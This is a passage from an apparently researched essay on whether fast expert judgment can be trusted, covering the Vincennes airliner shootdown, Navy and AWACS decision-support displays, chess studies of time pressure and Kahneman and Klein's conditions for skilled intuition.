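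The inquiry explained the mistake mainly by expectation and stress. In a passage that Hutchins and Duffy quote at second hand, it describes console operators trying unconsciously "to make available evidence fit a preconceived scenario". This closely fits the recognition-primed decision model. The crew thought they recognised an air attack in support of the gunboats, and expected the aircraft to descend towards them. The failure of that expectation should have warned them, as it warned the fire captain when the room above the basement fire did not cool. But the captain of the *Vincennes* learned the altitude from his crew, and they told him that the aircraft was descending, as an attacker would.

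Naturalistic researchers were wary of explaining errors in this way. Klein argued that biases found in the laboratory seldom do much damage in real work. In one of his examples, a biased doctor might miss one case of pneumonia a year but would correct the mistake when the patient failed to improve. The example does not apply well to a ship's captain, who cannot correct a missile launch. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison report in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* that Barnett, Perrin and Walrath tested trained naval personnel on anti-air tasks and found several of the standard biases, including a tendency to look for confirming evidence. That finding makes the inquiry's account plausible, but it does not show that this bias affected decisions on the *Vincennes*.

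Another explanation puts more weight on the displays. Klein noted that many people cited the shooting as a case of stress, but he listed it as an example of "an uninformative interface". AEGIS officers told his colleagues firmly that they wanted altitude on their main displays, not off to the side. Morrison and colleagues add that officers using the existing systems had to work out whether an aircraft was climbing or descending by comparing its current altitude with earlier figures they remembered, while handling their other tasks. The two explanations support each other, since a person who expects a descent is more likely to misremember a number in that direction.

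Ordinary memory errors may have been enough to make the crew of the *Vincennes* think the climbing airliner was descending. When Navy researchers later ran simulated air-defence scenarios, experienced teams forgot and confused the four-digit numbers that identify tracks, and recalled climbing aircraft as descending. The teams were under pressure, but they were not in combat. On the *Vincennes*, the airliner's track number changed during the incident, and some analysts think a crew member who asked about the old number got the altitude of a different aircraft, which was descending.

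Some critics blamed the captain's temperament more than any of this. David Carlson, who commanded the frigate *Sides* nearby, wrote in 1989 that the *Vincennes* had been too aggressive. Carlson had tracked the same aircraft and judged that it was no threat. His judgment suggests that a correct decision was possible in the time available, although he was not in a gunfight and did not have a crew telling him that an F-14 was diving at him.

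Speed was a smaller part of the disaster than it may seem, since the crew had about seven minutes, far longer than most of the fire officers took. The captain could not have deferred to the computer, as a supporter of the argument from speed might suggest he should have, because AEGIS did not identify the aircraft. It did have an accurate altitude that did not reach him, which is a reason for better access to the data. Deference would not have helped the Patriot missile crews who shot down allied aircraft in 2003, because their system had misclassified the aircraft.

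In his 1993 report, Klein found 25 poor decisions in a database of about 450 decision points, or roughly one in eighteen. The real rate is probably higher, because the firefighters, airline pilots and intensive care nurses who supplied the cases identified the errors themselves. In seven of the 25, an inexperienced person had relied on a past case that differed from the current one in some important way.

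### The Navy's programme and its first experiments

According to *Naturalistic Decision Making* (Klein, 2008), the Navy became interested in this field because the *Vincennes* shot down Flight 655. It set up a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. The programme also had to consider the opposite error. In 1987 the captain of the frigate *Stark* had decided that an approaching aircraft was not a threat, and members of his crew died when it attacked. Teaching crews to hold their fire longer would have made them less likely to shoot down another airliner but more likely to be hit by a real attacker.

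The researchers first studied the mistakes crews made with their existing equipment. Hutchins and Kowalski (1993), in *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, ran ten teams through three scenarios each on a simulator that copied the main stations of an AEGIS combat information centre. They set the scenarios in the Persian Gulf, where 120 to 180 ordinary ships and aircraft might be in view at once, and made some approaching aircraft deliberately ambiguous. These scenarios ended without a clear right answer, often with the aircraft flying away, as tends to happen in real life.

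An expert observer noted 148 errors, or about five in each run. The most common was losing track of the overall situation, which happened 33 times, more than half of them in one scenario. In 21 cases team members did not act on something a colleague had told them. Teams were late to notice or respond to an important contact 15 times and late to issue a standard warning ten times, but they warned an aircraft too early only twice. So these crews seldom acted in haste and were usually trying to keep up with too many things at once.

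Hutchins and Kowalski also saw how much the commanders depended on their support teams. Some teams passed information late or strayed from standard reports, and this hurt experienced captains' decisions. Few teams took active steps to find out what a pilot intended. Only one, for example, changed the ship's course to see whether the aircraft would turn to follow. Such a step creates a new cue, but it takes time that a commander in a hurry may feel he cannot spare.

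### A display built around expert judgment

The programme's designers then built a display to support the way officers already made decisions. The version they tested with naval officers had six main parts.

| Part of the display | What it showed | What it was meant to help with |
|---|---|---|
| Track summary | Current figures for one aircraft and the system's own threat assessment | Reading basic data quickly |
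| Track profile | The aircraft's altitude and range over time, with the reach of its weapons and the ship's | Feature matching |
| Response manager | Planned actions, with the earliest and latest range for each | Remembering what to do and when |
| Basis for assessment | Evidence for and against an assessment, and the assumptions needed to accept it | Story building |
| Comparison to norms | Coloured squares showing how well the aircraft fitted known types | Feature matching |
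| Priority list and alerts | The most pressing aircraft, in order, and recent changes | Not losing sight of other aircraft |

Hutchins and colleagues distinguish a command display, which gives people instructions, from a status display, which shows them the system's information about the situation. With a command display, an officer who wants to check the advice has to work backwards from the order to possible reasons for it. They wanted officers to see the reasons, because a decision to fire is too serious to take on trust. The response manager combined the two types by naming the next action and showing the aircraft approaching the range at which that action would work.

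The designers also changed their minds about how much the software should leave out. In 1993 Hutchins and Kowalski planned a system that would filter out ordinary traffic and show only possible threats. In 1996 Morrison and colleagues wrote that the system should not filter the data or process it heavily. Experienced officers had meanwhile told the researchers that they wanted to see the raw data before deciding to fire. Rummel (1995), in *Subjective Evaluation of Human-Computer Interface Options for a Tactical Decision Support System*, asked experienced officers which versions of each window they preferred and how they would use them. He sorted them into analysts, validaters and reluctant users, so a display designed around expert thinking did not suit all of them.

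The system ranked the aircraft by priority and labeled them as threats or non-threats. Rummel wrote that it made no decisions of its own, but that was true only of decisions to act. The rankings and labels were assessments, and the AEGIS interviews suggest that officers use most of their judgment on assessment. After the trial, the officers asked for the power to override both the rankings and the labels.

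### How the display did in tests

Morrison and colleagues tested the display with eight expert teams, each led by a captain and a tactical action officer. Every team did two scenarios with its usual equipment and two with the new display added, and the researchers varied the order so that practice would not favour either condition. The scenarios were crowded peacekeeping missions with many ambiguous aircraft.

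At set points the experimenters asked each team which tracks mattered most and compared the answers with those of five independent experts. Teams with the display named significantly more of the critical aircraft early and midway through a scenario. There was no difference late in the scenario, perhaps because the important aircraft were obvious by then. Teams were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against an imminent threat when they had the display. They warned aircraft and pointed fire-control radar at them about as often with the display as without it.

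The teams talked less, mainly because they no longer had to ask one another for basic figures. About a fifth of all communication was to clear up uncertainty, such as about a track's position or identity. With the display, less of this talk concerned speed and altitude and slightly more concerned ambiguous orders, though the second change was not statistically significant. The researchers thought officers had become more precise about which track they meant. That would be useful, given the possible confusion over track numbers on the *Vincennes*.

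Officers disliked one part of the display, the comparison to norms, which did the feature matching for them by showing at a glance how well an aircraft fitted each type. They didn't use it as the designers had intended, and the designers left it out of the next version. Officers rated the track profile highly. It supported the same strategy, but showed what the aircraft had done and left the matching to the officer. The trial could not measure what each part contributed to performance, so this is evidence only of what officers wanted.

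The trial also had only eight teams, and the people who designed the display ran the test. None of the measures shows whether a team would have held its fire against an airliner. The simulator fed its data directly into the display, so the trial could not show how officers would cope if the display was wrong, which is what a commander relying on AI decision support would most want to know.

In a similar project, Klein and colleagues redesigned the screens used by weapons directors, who guide fighters from the US Air Force's airborne radar aircraft, known as AWACS. They interviewed directors to learn which judgments were hard, such as finding the nearest tanker for an aircraft short of fuel, and redrew the screens to make those easier. Seventeen directors with between 266 and 4,300 hours on the old screens trained for 4.5 hours on the new ones. In simulated missions, they let 20% fewer enemy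 strikes through and lost 15% fewer friendly aircraft with the new screens than with the old. An experienced director who did not know which screens they were using also rated their performance higher with the new ones. Klein had helped to design the new screens, but the results suggest that showing experts the right cues can improve their decisions without a machine that recommends what to do.

### Army staffs and the planning of operations

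The evidence on army officers is thinner. Klein lists tank platoon leaders among the people whose decisions the model describes. A platoon leader commands a handful of tanks and can see much of what he is fighting, so his situation is more like a fire captain's than a general's.

Above that level, staffs make most of the plans. The US Army's standard planning procedure has a staff develop several courses of action, test each one against the enemy's likely moves, and compare the results. Klein's team found that fire officers did not use this method. In 1999, John Schmitt, a former Marine officer, and Gary Klein proposed an alternative called the recognitional planning model. Instead of comparing several courses of action, the commander and staff identify a promising one early, usually from experience. They then work out its details, test it against the enemy's likely moves to find its weaknesses,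 and turn the improved version into orders.

The trials of this model have been planning exercises with small numbers of officers, and its supporters mainly claim that it saves time. An exercise can show that a staff finishes sooner and that experienced judges find the plan no worse, but not how the plan would have fared against a real enemy. The method also leaves the risk, seen in the overpass rescue, that nobody thinks of the best option in time.

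Military doctrine had already begun to adopt these ideas. *Warfighting* (1997), the Marine Corps's basic manual, which Schmitt drafted, describes decision-making as sometimes an intuitive process based on experience and sometimes an analytical comparison of several options. It associates intuition more with lower levels of command and fluid, uncertain situations, and analysis more with higher levels and deliberate planning. The US Army's 2003 manual on command also describes both ways of deciding. Neither manual is evidence that intuitive decisions are good, but both accept that an officer can exercise judgment without comparing options. An armed force with such a manual cannot easily argue that a commander has handed a decision to a machine just because the commander made it in seconds.

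The manuals' caution about higher levels matches what little evidence there is. The nearest comparison is perhaps the senior commanders at the large forest fire, who mostly compared options when a question was organisational. A general running a campaign faces many organisational questions, such as which units to commit and which allies to consult. Klein thought that calculating the best option could work with plenty of time and very clear goals, but campaigns often allow the time and lack very clear goals.

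The AEGIS officers were also deciding about a few aircraft that would attack or leave within minutes. A headquarters choosing tomorrow's targets has more time to think, but it may wait weeks to learn what a strike achieved, if it ever does. The studies of captains and platoon leaders do not show that a commander at such a headquarters can recognise a good target list on sight.

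## Controlled tests of whether quality survives speed

The fire commanders and naval officers in the interview studies chose quickly, but the researchers could seldom score their choices. In chess, strong players and computer programs can rate any move, and a tournament player's Elo rating measures the player's skill. A player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) per game, counting a draw as half a point. This is 0.64 for a lead of 100 points and 0.91 for a lead of 400. Strong club players reach about 2000, and grandmasters are usually around 2500.

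People often run together three claims about fast expert choices:

- Experts in a hurry choose better than less skilled people in a hurry.
- Experts in a hurry choose well enough to act on.
- Experts in a hurry choose as well as they would with more time.

Malcolm Gladwell's book *Blink* went further than any of these. According to eSchool News' *Is the power of intuition overrated* (2012), he suggested that people sometimes do better to rely on intuition than to think. A weaker finding is enough to refute the strong form of the argument from speed, that nobody can judge in the time available. If hurried experts reliably beat hurried novices, they must be responding to something in the situation that novices miss. Whether more time would have helped them is a separate question, and it matters most to a commander who could ask for another minute.

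### Recognising a position

In *Thought and Choice in Chess* (1978), the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot reported what players told him as they thought aloud over real positions. He wanted to know why masters find good moves that weaker players overlook. According to Larrick and Feiler's summary in *Expertise in Decision Making* (2015), masters quickly came up with a few very good moves, while novices considered more moves with less idea of which were promising. De Groot also found that a world champion understood a position better after five seconds than a candidate master, himself a strong player, did after 15 minutes.

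Chase and Simon (1973) looked for the source of this advantage. They briefly showed players a chess position and asked them to rebuild it from memory. A master could do this far better than weaker players when the position came from a real game, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers scattered the same number of pieces at random. So masters have better memory for familiar arrangements of pieces but not in general, much as a reader remembers words more easily than strings of letters. Chase and Simon estimated that a master can recognise between 50,000 and 100,000 patterns.

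Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, trace naturalistic decision making back to this work, and the recognition-primed decision model uses the same idea. But remembering a position is different from choosing a good move, and Chase and Simon tested very few players. Other researchers had to test how the quality of moves changes when players have less time.

### Strong players in a hurry

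Calderwood, Klein and Crandall (1988) compared masters with weaker tournament players in normal games and in blitz games, which allow only seconds for each move. A grandmaster rated the moves. The masters' moves lost little quality in blitz, while the weaker players' moves lost more. One would expect this if masters depend more on recognition, which takes almost no time.

Burns reached a similar conclusion from tournament results. *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (2004) examined three samples of blitz chess in which each player had five minutes for the whole game. Blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variation in players' overall ratings, although players had less than 5% of the normal time. Players who are strong at normal speed are therefore mostly strong at blitz too.

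A more extreme case is Garry Kasparov, who as world champion played about half a dozen grandmasters at once and had to divide his time among them. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, found that he played only slightly below his normal rating. The drop was about 100 points, and van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007), in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, objected to calling that slight. It would have moved him from first in the world to about tenth at the time, and to about sixtieth by the time they were writing. By the Elo formula, Kasparov with full time would have scored about 64% against himself under this time pressure. Both descriptions are fair, because he was clearly weaker but still played like one of the ten or so best players in the world.

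Van Harreveld and his co-authors also got results that fit poorly with the idea that time pressure hurts strong players less. In both online chess games and world championship matches, the difference in skill between two players predicted the result less well as time limits got tighter. They concluded that slow thinking is at least as important for strong players as for weak ones. The conflict with the 1988 study may come partly from the measure, because one blunder can lose a game of otherwise good moves while barely changing the average move rating.

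Both sides agree that skill still counts in fast games, but they disagree about how much of it survives and whether fast games isolate recognition. *There Is Time for Calculation in Speed Chess* (2016) challenges the assumption that blitz players have no time to work out moves and replies. A five-minute game of 40 moves leaves each player an average of 7.5 seconds a move, which may be enough to look a little way ahead. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to prove that chess skill consists of recognition, but it matters less here, because a player who calculates quickly has their own reasons for a move just as much as one who recognises the position.

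### First moves and second thoughts

The recognition-primed decision model predicts more specifically that the first option an expert thinks of will usually be good. Klein, Wolf, Militello and Zsambok (1995) asked chess players to name moves as they came to mind, and compared the ratings of the first moves with those of all the legal moves in the same positions. The first moves were much better than the legal moves as a whole. This supports the model, but the comparison is lenient, because most legal moves in a chess position are bad and even a moderate player dismisses them without noticing.

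In *The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts' superior tactical decision-making* (2012), Moxley and colleagues set a harder test by comparing the move each player first preferred with the one they finally chose. They gave chess players tactical problems that had a clear best move and scored both moves with chess software. Both the experts, whose average rating was 2194, and the less skilled players improved significantly with deliberation, on easy problems as well as hard ones.

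A player rated 2194 is very good but is not a grandmaster. Medvegy, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?*, repeated the comparison with players of a wider range of strength. Most of the 34 came from the European Universities Chess Championship in Budapest. They fell into three groups:

- ten "advanced" players rated under 2000, with an average of 1659;
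- fourteen "experts" rated between 2000 and 2399, with an average of 2227;
- ten "masters" rated above that, with an average of 2506, six of them grandmasters.

Each player saw four positions, two calling for tactics (short sequences of forcing moves) and two for long-term strategy. They had 15 seconds to write down a move, 45 seconds to list other candidates, and then four minutes to calculate before giving a final answer. Two grandmasters rated every move from 1 to 5 with a chess engine's help, where 1 was a blunder that led to a clearly lost position, 2 was an inaccurate move that might cause problems, 3 was a move that held the balance, and 5 was the best move.

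The average rating across all players rose from 3.05 after 15 seconds to 3.36 with the extra time. The two weaker groups accounted for the gain, mainly in the tactical positions. The masters' fast moves were as good as their slow ones, and the first move they thought of was significantly better than the second or third.

This is the best evidence in the chess studies that some people lose nothing by deciding fast, but it comes from 40 fast moves, made by ten masters in four positions. A sample that small could easily miss a modest gain from extra time. The difference between the groups in how much they gained from it had a p-value of .07, above the usual .05 threshold. The players also gave their fast and slow answers to the same position one after the other, so a master who liked his first move may simply have kept it.

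*Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent* (Raab, Klenk and colleagues, 2026) reports the same test on 92 players from the German Chess Association's mailing list, most of them weaker than the earlier masters. The players kept their first move as their final choice only 37% of the time, and their first moves were not significantly better than the later ones they listed. The researchers took this to mean that trusting the first idea works reliably only at higher levels of skill.

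They also concluded that intuitive choices were no worse than deliberate ones, which is hard to reconcile with their own averages. On the grandmasters' scale, moves made in 15 seconds averaged 2.32 and final moves averaged 2.93. That is almost twice the gain in the 2022 study, and the chess engine's ratings also improved. The significance tests reported beside these averages compare tactical positions with strategic ones, not fast moves with slow ones. The averages suggest that these players' fast moves were worse and, on the whole, not good enough, since 2.32 is closer to the rating for a move that might cause problems than to the rating for one that holds the balance.

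One of the tactical positions shows how much calculation can matter. The players chose 14 different moves for White, and only one of them left White ahead, according to the engine's evaluation.

### Large collections of games

Experiments with a few dozen players can't measure small differences well. Chabris and Hearst (2003) used a chess program to find the mistakes that grandmasters made in hundreds of serious games, some at normal speed and some much faster. The grandmasters made larger and more frequent mistakes in the faster games, with roughly seven serious mistakes per thousand moves, compared with five in the slow games.

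By these figures, more time would have spared the grandmasters more than a quarter of their serious mistakes in the rapid games, so their fast moves were not as good as their slow ones. But even in the rapid games they made a serious mistake only about once in 140 moves, which would be good enough for most purposes. The players were not in an experiment and may have cared less about the rapid games, so the clock may not explain the whole difference.

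Chabris and Hearst took their results as evidence that looking ahead matters more in chess than pattern recognition. Gobet replied to them in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, and he has argued that their data support theories based on recognition. They disagree about how grandmasters find their moves, but on either account the grandmasters played worse when they had less time.

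Difficulty may matter more than time or skill. Pacific Standard's *Why Do People Make Mistakes in Chess (or Medicine or Driving)?* describes a study that compared how often players blundered with how many of their possible moves were blunders. One extra bad move among five possible moves raised the error rate about as much as taking 600 points off the player's rating. Time made almost no difference unless players had less than ten seconds for a move. The researchers used positions with only a few pieces left, for which computers have worked out the result of every move, so the ten-second threshold may not hold for more crowded positions. Still, the finding suggests that having 15 seconds to decide may be very different from having four.

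In the most recent large study, Uwe Sunde, an economist at LMU Munich, and his co-authors used chess engines to score moves from professional tournaments and compared the scores with the time players had taken. Faster moves were better on average, even after the researchers allowed for the difficulty of the position and the pressure of the clock. Neuroscience News' *Thinking Longer Leads to Worse Decisions* presents this in its headline as cause and effect, but the study can't show that because nobody made the players hurry. They moved quickly when they saw what to do and slowly when they did not, and Sunde suggests that long thinking is a sign that a player finds the position hard. A player forced to move quickly in a position he did not understand might do even worse.

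When an expert who normally decides at once takes a long time, the delay is evidence that recognition has failed. The chiefs at the pumping-station fire, who argued for two days, were an extreme case. A staff that notices such hesitation could treat it as a reason to get help or choose a reversible action, rather than as slowness to train away.

### Handball, handbags and skin disease

Firefighting has no equivalent of a chess engine for determining what the best order would have been. Kahneman and Klein point out that researchers in naturalistic decision making usually have to define expertise by peer judgment, and that chess ratings are a rare exception. Team sport is somewhat closer to combat than chess is, because the players and the ball are moving and opponents try to mislead one another.

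Joseph Johnson and Markus Raab (2003) showed handball players a scene from a game and asked what the player with the ball should do. The players gave their first idea immediately, then listed other options and chose the one they thought best. Their ideas tended to come in order of quality, best first. In the summary by Medvegy and colleagues, skilled players stopped after three or four options and chose the first in more than 60% of cases. Johnson and Raab called this rule "Take the First". Since later options tended to be worse, a player who kept generating them had more chances to replace a good idea with a worse one.

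This is close to what the recognition-primed decision model predicts, and it is better evidence than the interviews because the researchers could compare an option with others that the same person produced. However, the players were watching a scene, with no defender running at them. The ratings of the options also relied on experts' opinions, whereas in chess, engines stronger than any human player can rate the moves. The study supports the claim that a skilled person's first option is usually good. It is weaker support for the claim that more time does not help, because a player could also use the time to look again at the defenders instead of coming up with more options.

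Dane and colleagues (2012), in *When should I trust my gut?*, compared intuitive with analytical decisions in two laboratory studies, one about basketball and the other about spotting fake designer handbags. Intuition did better relative to analysis among people who knew the subject well than among those who did not. Because this result is relative, it does not show that experts' intuitions were accurate.

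An experiment with doctors comes closer to professional judgment, although it had no time limit. Larrick and Feiler describe how Kulatunga-Moruzi, Brooks and Norman (2004) gave doctors a photograph of a skin condition, a list of the features visible in the photograph, or the list followed by the photograph. Residents, who were still in training, made more accurate diagnoses when they read the list before seeing the photograph. Family doctors and dermatologists did best when they looked at the photograph in their usual way, and were less accurate when they used the list, even though everything on it was true. Listing and weighing every feature therefore does not always improve on an expert's first look.

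The studies support the three claims to different degrees:

| Study | Do hurried experts beat hurried weaker people? | Are fast choices good enough? | Are fast choices as good as slow ones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calderwood, Klein and Crandall, chess | Yes | Yes for masters | Nearly, for masters |
| Van Harreveld and colleagues, chess | Yes, but by less as time gets shorter | No test | Probably not |
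| Klein and colleagues (1995), chess | No test | Yes, by a lenient standard | No test |
| Chabris and Hearst, chess | No test | Serious mistakes stayed rare | No, even for grandmasters |
| Moxley and colleagues, chess | Not the main question | No clear standard | No |
| Medvegy and colleagues, chess | Yes | Yes for masters | Yes for ten masters, no for the rest |
| Raab and colleagues, chess | In some positions | Mostly not | No, judging by the averages |
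| Johnson and Raab, handball | No test in this study | Yes, in experts' opinion | First ideas were better than later ones |

There is strong evidence from several methods that skill survives speed. The evidence that experts' fast choices are good enough is fairly good for people at the top of their field, but it weakens quickly below that level. A chess player rated 1900 would beat almost anyone who plays casually, but may do badly in a tactical position with only 15 seconds to choose a move. Most of the evidence goes against the claim that experts lose nothing by hurrying, with the main exception being a study of ten masters.

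### Why chess is an imperfect stand-in for combat

A chess player can see the whole board, knows what every piece is, and doesn't depend on colleagues to report positions over a headset. More than half of the AEGIS officers' decisions were about what was going on, and a chess player can skip most of that work. Chess studies therefore provide little evidence about how speed affects the part of the job that went wrong on the *Vincennes*.

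Chess also leaves less room for deception than war does. A player may hide a plan but cannot disguise a queen as a pawn or move a rook diagonally. An enemy in war can use decoys, copy civilian signals, or break off a familiar pattern halfway through because he knows the other side has learned it. A pattern that a chess master learned in 1990 still means the same thing today, but an officer's patterns may be out of date within a week of fighting.

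Chess experiments also can't test how well hurried people invent options, because the rules determine every legal move. A player who overlooks a good move has missed an option that was already available on the board. The lieutenant at the overpass rescue had to come up with his own options, and he failed to think of a rope.

These differences all make fast recognition work better in chess than in combat, which suggests that results from masters are closer to the best case than the normal one. But exact calculation matters far more in chess than in most fighting. With four more minutes on a tactical position, a player may find a sequence that wins by force, while a commander with an incomplete picture may only calculate more precisely from facts that are wrong or have changed. Extra time may therefore help a commander less than it helps a chess expert, unless the commander uses it to get better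 information, as one team in the naval simulations did by changing the ship's course.

Mistakes also have more serious consequences in command than in chess. A chess player who makes a slightly inferior move can usually recover, so an average rating gives a reasonable idea of whether fast play is good enough. A captain who fires at an airliner can't correct the error, and a low rate of serious mistakes may still be too high when each one kills people. How low the rate must be depends on what happens if the captain waits, and waiting can also lead to deaths, as it did on the *Stark*.

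The players and doctors in these experiments also had no machine recommending an answer, though the researchers did give the doctors lists of symptoms. The results show what people can do quickly from what they see for themselves. A hurried expert who gets a recommendation along with the position has an additional cue, which may lead them to stop looking.

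## The conditions under which fast expert judgment can be trusted

Nobody can score most of the orders that officers give at a fire or in a combat information centre the way a chess engine can score a master's hurried move. A superior deciding whether to rely on an officer's quick judgment therefore needs another way to tell skill from luck. In a 2009 paper, Kahneman and Klein proposed looking at the task and the officer's opportunities to learn it, and ignoring how sure the officer feels.

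### Two research traditions

Klein came to the question from naturalistic decision making. Kahneman helped found the "heuristics and biases" tradition, which studies people's mental shortcuts and the errors that follow from them. That tradition goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl, who in 1954 reviewed about 20 studies comparing forecasts by human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with forecasts from simple statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in almost every study, even though they used only part of the information the clinicians had.

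Kahneman read Meehl's book in 1955, while assessing candidates for officer training in the Israel Defense Forces. After watching candidates in field tests and interviewing them, he felt he could tell how they would do in training and eventually in combat. Results from the officer school showed that his assessments predicted almost nothing, but he felt just as sure about later candidates. He named this feeling the illusion of validity.

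Formulas are more accurate than clinicians partly because clinicians are inconsistent. In a 1970 study, Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to decide from personality tests which of 861 patients were psychotic and which neurotic. He then built a statistical model of each clinician's judgments. The models weighed the same evidence the same way every time, and on new cases they were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated.

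The two traditions also measure experts against different standards. Klein's colleagues compare a professional with the best people in the profession, whereas Kahneman's compare the professional with the best available formula. Experienced clinicians can beat novices and still lose to a formula. Proving that an officer has real skill is therefore enough to show that he can judge in seconds, but to show that he should overrule a machine, he must also have knowledge that the machine lacks.

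Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree and found that they mostly didn't. Kahneman does not believe that fast thinking is a poor substitute for judgment no matter who does it, though Allen and Husain's hyperwar argument depends on his holding that view. The joint paper describes most intuitive judgments as "skilled, appropriate, and eventually successful", and Kahneman and Klein differ over how common the exceptions are. They also point out that the recognition-primed decision model is partly deliberate. Recognition brings an action to mind automatically, but mental simulation takes conscious effort, so the lieutenant at the overpass did some deliberating in his minute.

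### Valid cues and the chance to learn them

Kahneman and Klein adopt the definition of the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, who held that skilled intuition is simply recognition. A cue in the situation gives the expert access to something stored in memory. Two conditions follow from this definition.

1. The environment must have high validity. There must be stable relationships between cues that someone could in principle identify and what happens next, or between the cues and the results of possible actions.
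2. The person must have had enough opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice with feedback that is both quick and unambiguous.

A burning building probably gives early signs that it is about to collapse, so a fire commander can learn to recognize them. There are probably no such signs of a stock's future price, because buyers would already have acted on any public information that predicted it, so a trader's hunches about individual stocks don't become reliable with experience.

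Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter (1993) studied nurses who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. The nurses could not at first say how they knew. The researchers asked them about particular cases and identified a range of cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a nurse relying on general training would have misread them. Crandall and a colleague later confirmed the cues with nurses at another hospital and wrote a course to teach them.

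These nurses saw many sick babies, and the blood tests gave them the feedback they needed. But Kahneman and Klein do not say how many times a nurse suspected an infection that was not there, so their account is better evidence for the existence of valid cues than for any particular success rate.

Larrick and Feiler note that people stop improving when their experience no longer challenges them, which is why thousands of hours of city driving do not produce a racing driver. By the same reasoning, a radar operator who has watched airliners for ten years may have learned very little about attackers.

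In some environments, people learn the wrong lesson from the regularities they observe. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called these environments "wicked". One of his examples is an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to predict which patients on the ward would develop typhoid. He felt each suspected patient's tongue without washing his hands between patients, so his predictions came true because he was infecting people. Each case gave him prompt and apparently clear feedback, which made him more confident in a skill he did not have.

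Incomplete feedback can also mislead. Managers see how the people they hired perform, but not how the rejected candidates would have performed, so they can't easily learn whether the qualities they look for predict performance.

### Why confidence is a poor guide

Correct and incorrect intuitions both come to mind unprompted as a single answer, and people can't tell from the feeling which kind they have. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think that the ball costs ten cents. It costs five, which is easy to check, but about half the students at universities such as MIT and Harvard gave the wrong answer.

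Kahneman and Klein argue that people's confidence often depends on how consistent their information is and much less on its quality. Flimsy but repetitive evidence therefore produces too much confidence. An officer who hears the same identification from three colleagues may feel that he has three pieces of evidence when all three got it from one console. On the *Vincennes*, three reports were consistent with one another but false: that the aircraft was an F-14, that it was descending and that it was speeding up. In a later McKinsey interview, Kahneman said he would want decision-makers to check whether their information came from several sources or from one source repeated in different ways.

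When people say they are 90% sure of a prediction, they are typically right about 70% of the time, according to Larrick and Feiler. Weather forecasters are an exception. When they gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time. Their confidence probably matched the results because they forecast every day and learn within a day whether they were right.

National security officials are less well calibrated than the forecasters, and less well calibrated than most people. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), by the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman, analyses more than 60,000 assessments by officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. Dartmouth, his university, summarises the work in *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025). According to that summary, the roughly 1,900 officials were students at war colleges and similar institutions, and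 statements they thought 90% likely to be true were true about 60% of the time. They were especially prone to false positives. Two minutes of training improved their performance significantly, so some of the problem may lie in how people use the probability scale. Judging statements about the world, as these officials did, is very different from judging a radar track or a burning house. Still, many future senior commanders attend these colleges, and their confidence would be a bad reason to trust them.

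Feedback does not quickly correct overconfidence. In *Improving medical residents’ self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, researchers gave half of 69 trainee doctors feedback as they worked through 12 cases. The trainees who got feedback were no better than the others at matching their confidence to their accuracy. The main difference was that they were less confident on the cases they had got right.

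The experts Klein studies seem less prone to overconfidence. Weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists typically refuse to judge questions outside their field, and Kahneman and Klein suggest that clear feedback and direct consequences for error teach people where their competence ends. An officer approving a strike on a distant building doesn't bear those consequences as a fire captain inside a burning house does, and he may never find out that he was wrong.

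Experts are good at noticing that a situation is odd, as the captain above the basement fire did, but much worse at noticing that their own judgment has no basis. An officer's unease about what he sees is therefore better evidence than his certainty.

### Skilled and unskilled professions

In a 1992 review of the research, the psychologist James Shanteau found real expertise in some professions and little in others. In Kahneman and Klein's summary, the skilled group included chess masters, test pilots, livestock judges, grain inspectors, accountants and photo interpreters. The unskilled group included stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts.

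*Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992) attributes the conflicting findings about experts partly to the kinds of work researchers had studied. Decision researchers had mostly studied experts who predict behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists had mostly studied experts in subjects that don't change, such as physics. Experts also did better when outcomes were predictable and when they had plenty of experience and good feedback.

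A photo interpreter judges whether an object in an image is a tank, and someone can often check the answer. An intelligence analyst studying the same enemy may have to predict what its government will do next year, which no one can check until then. AI decision support can put both questions on one screen, and an officer who is good at identifying tanks may not notice when he has moved on to predicting what a government will do.

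Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared in both of Shanteau's groups because they were skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the norm in most professions. Auditors, for example, may judge accounts receivable well and signs of fraud badly. Professionals have trouble recognizing which tasks they are skilled at because they use the same knowledge for all of them, and their superiors find it no easier to tell.

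Skill can fail even on a task with the same logic as a familiar one. In *A Sharp Test of the Portability of Expertise*, Green, Rao and Rothschild (2016) gave experts a problem that was logically identical to one they were good at, but without its usual context. The experts' performance plummeted because they had learned to respond to particular cues that were missing from the new problem.

Later research is more favourable to intelligence analysts than Shanteau's list is. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* cites evidence that analysts are relatively good at strategic forecasting, and experiments in which British analysts showed little sign of favouring evidence for what they already believed. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, argue that the techniques agencies teach analysts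 are only loosely based on the science of judgment and may be making their work worse.

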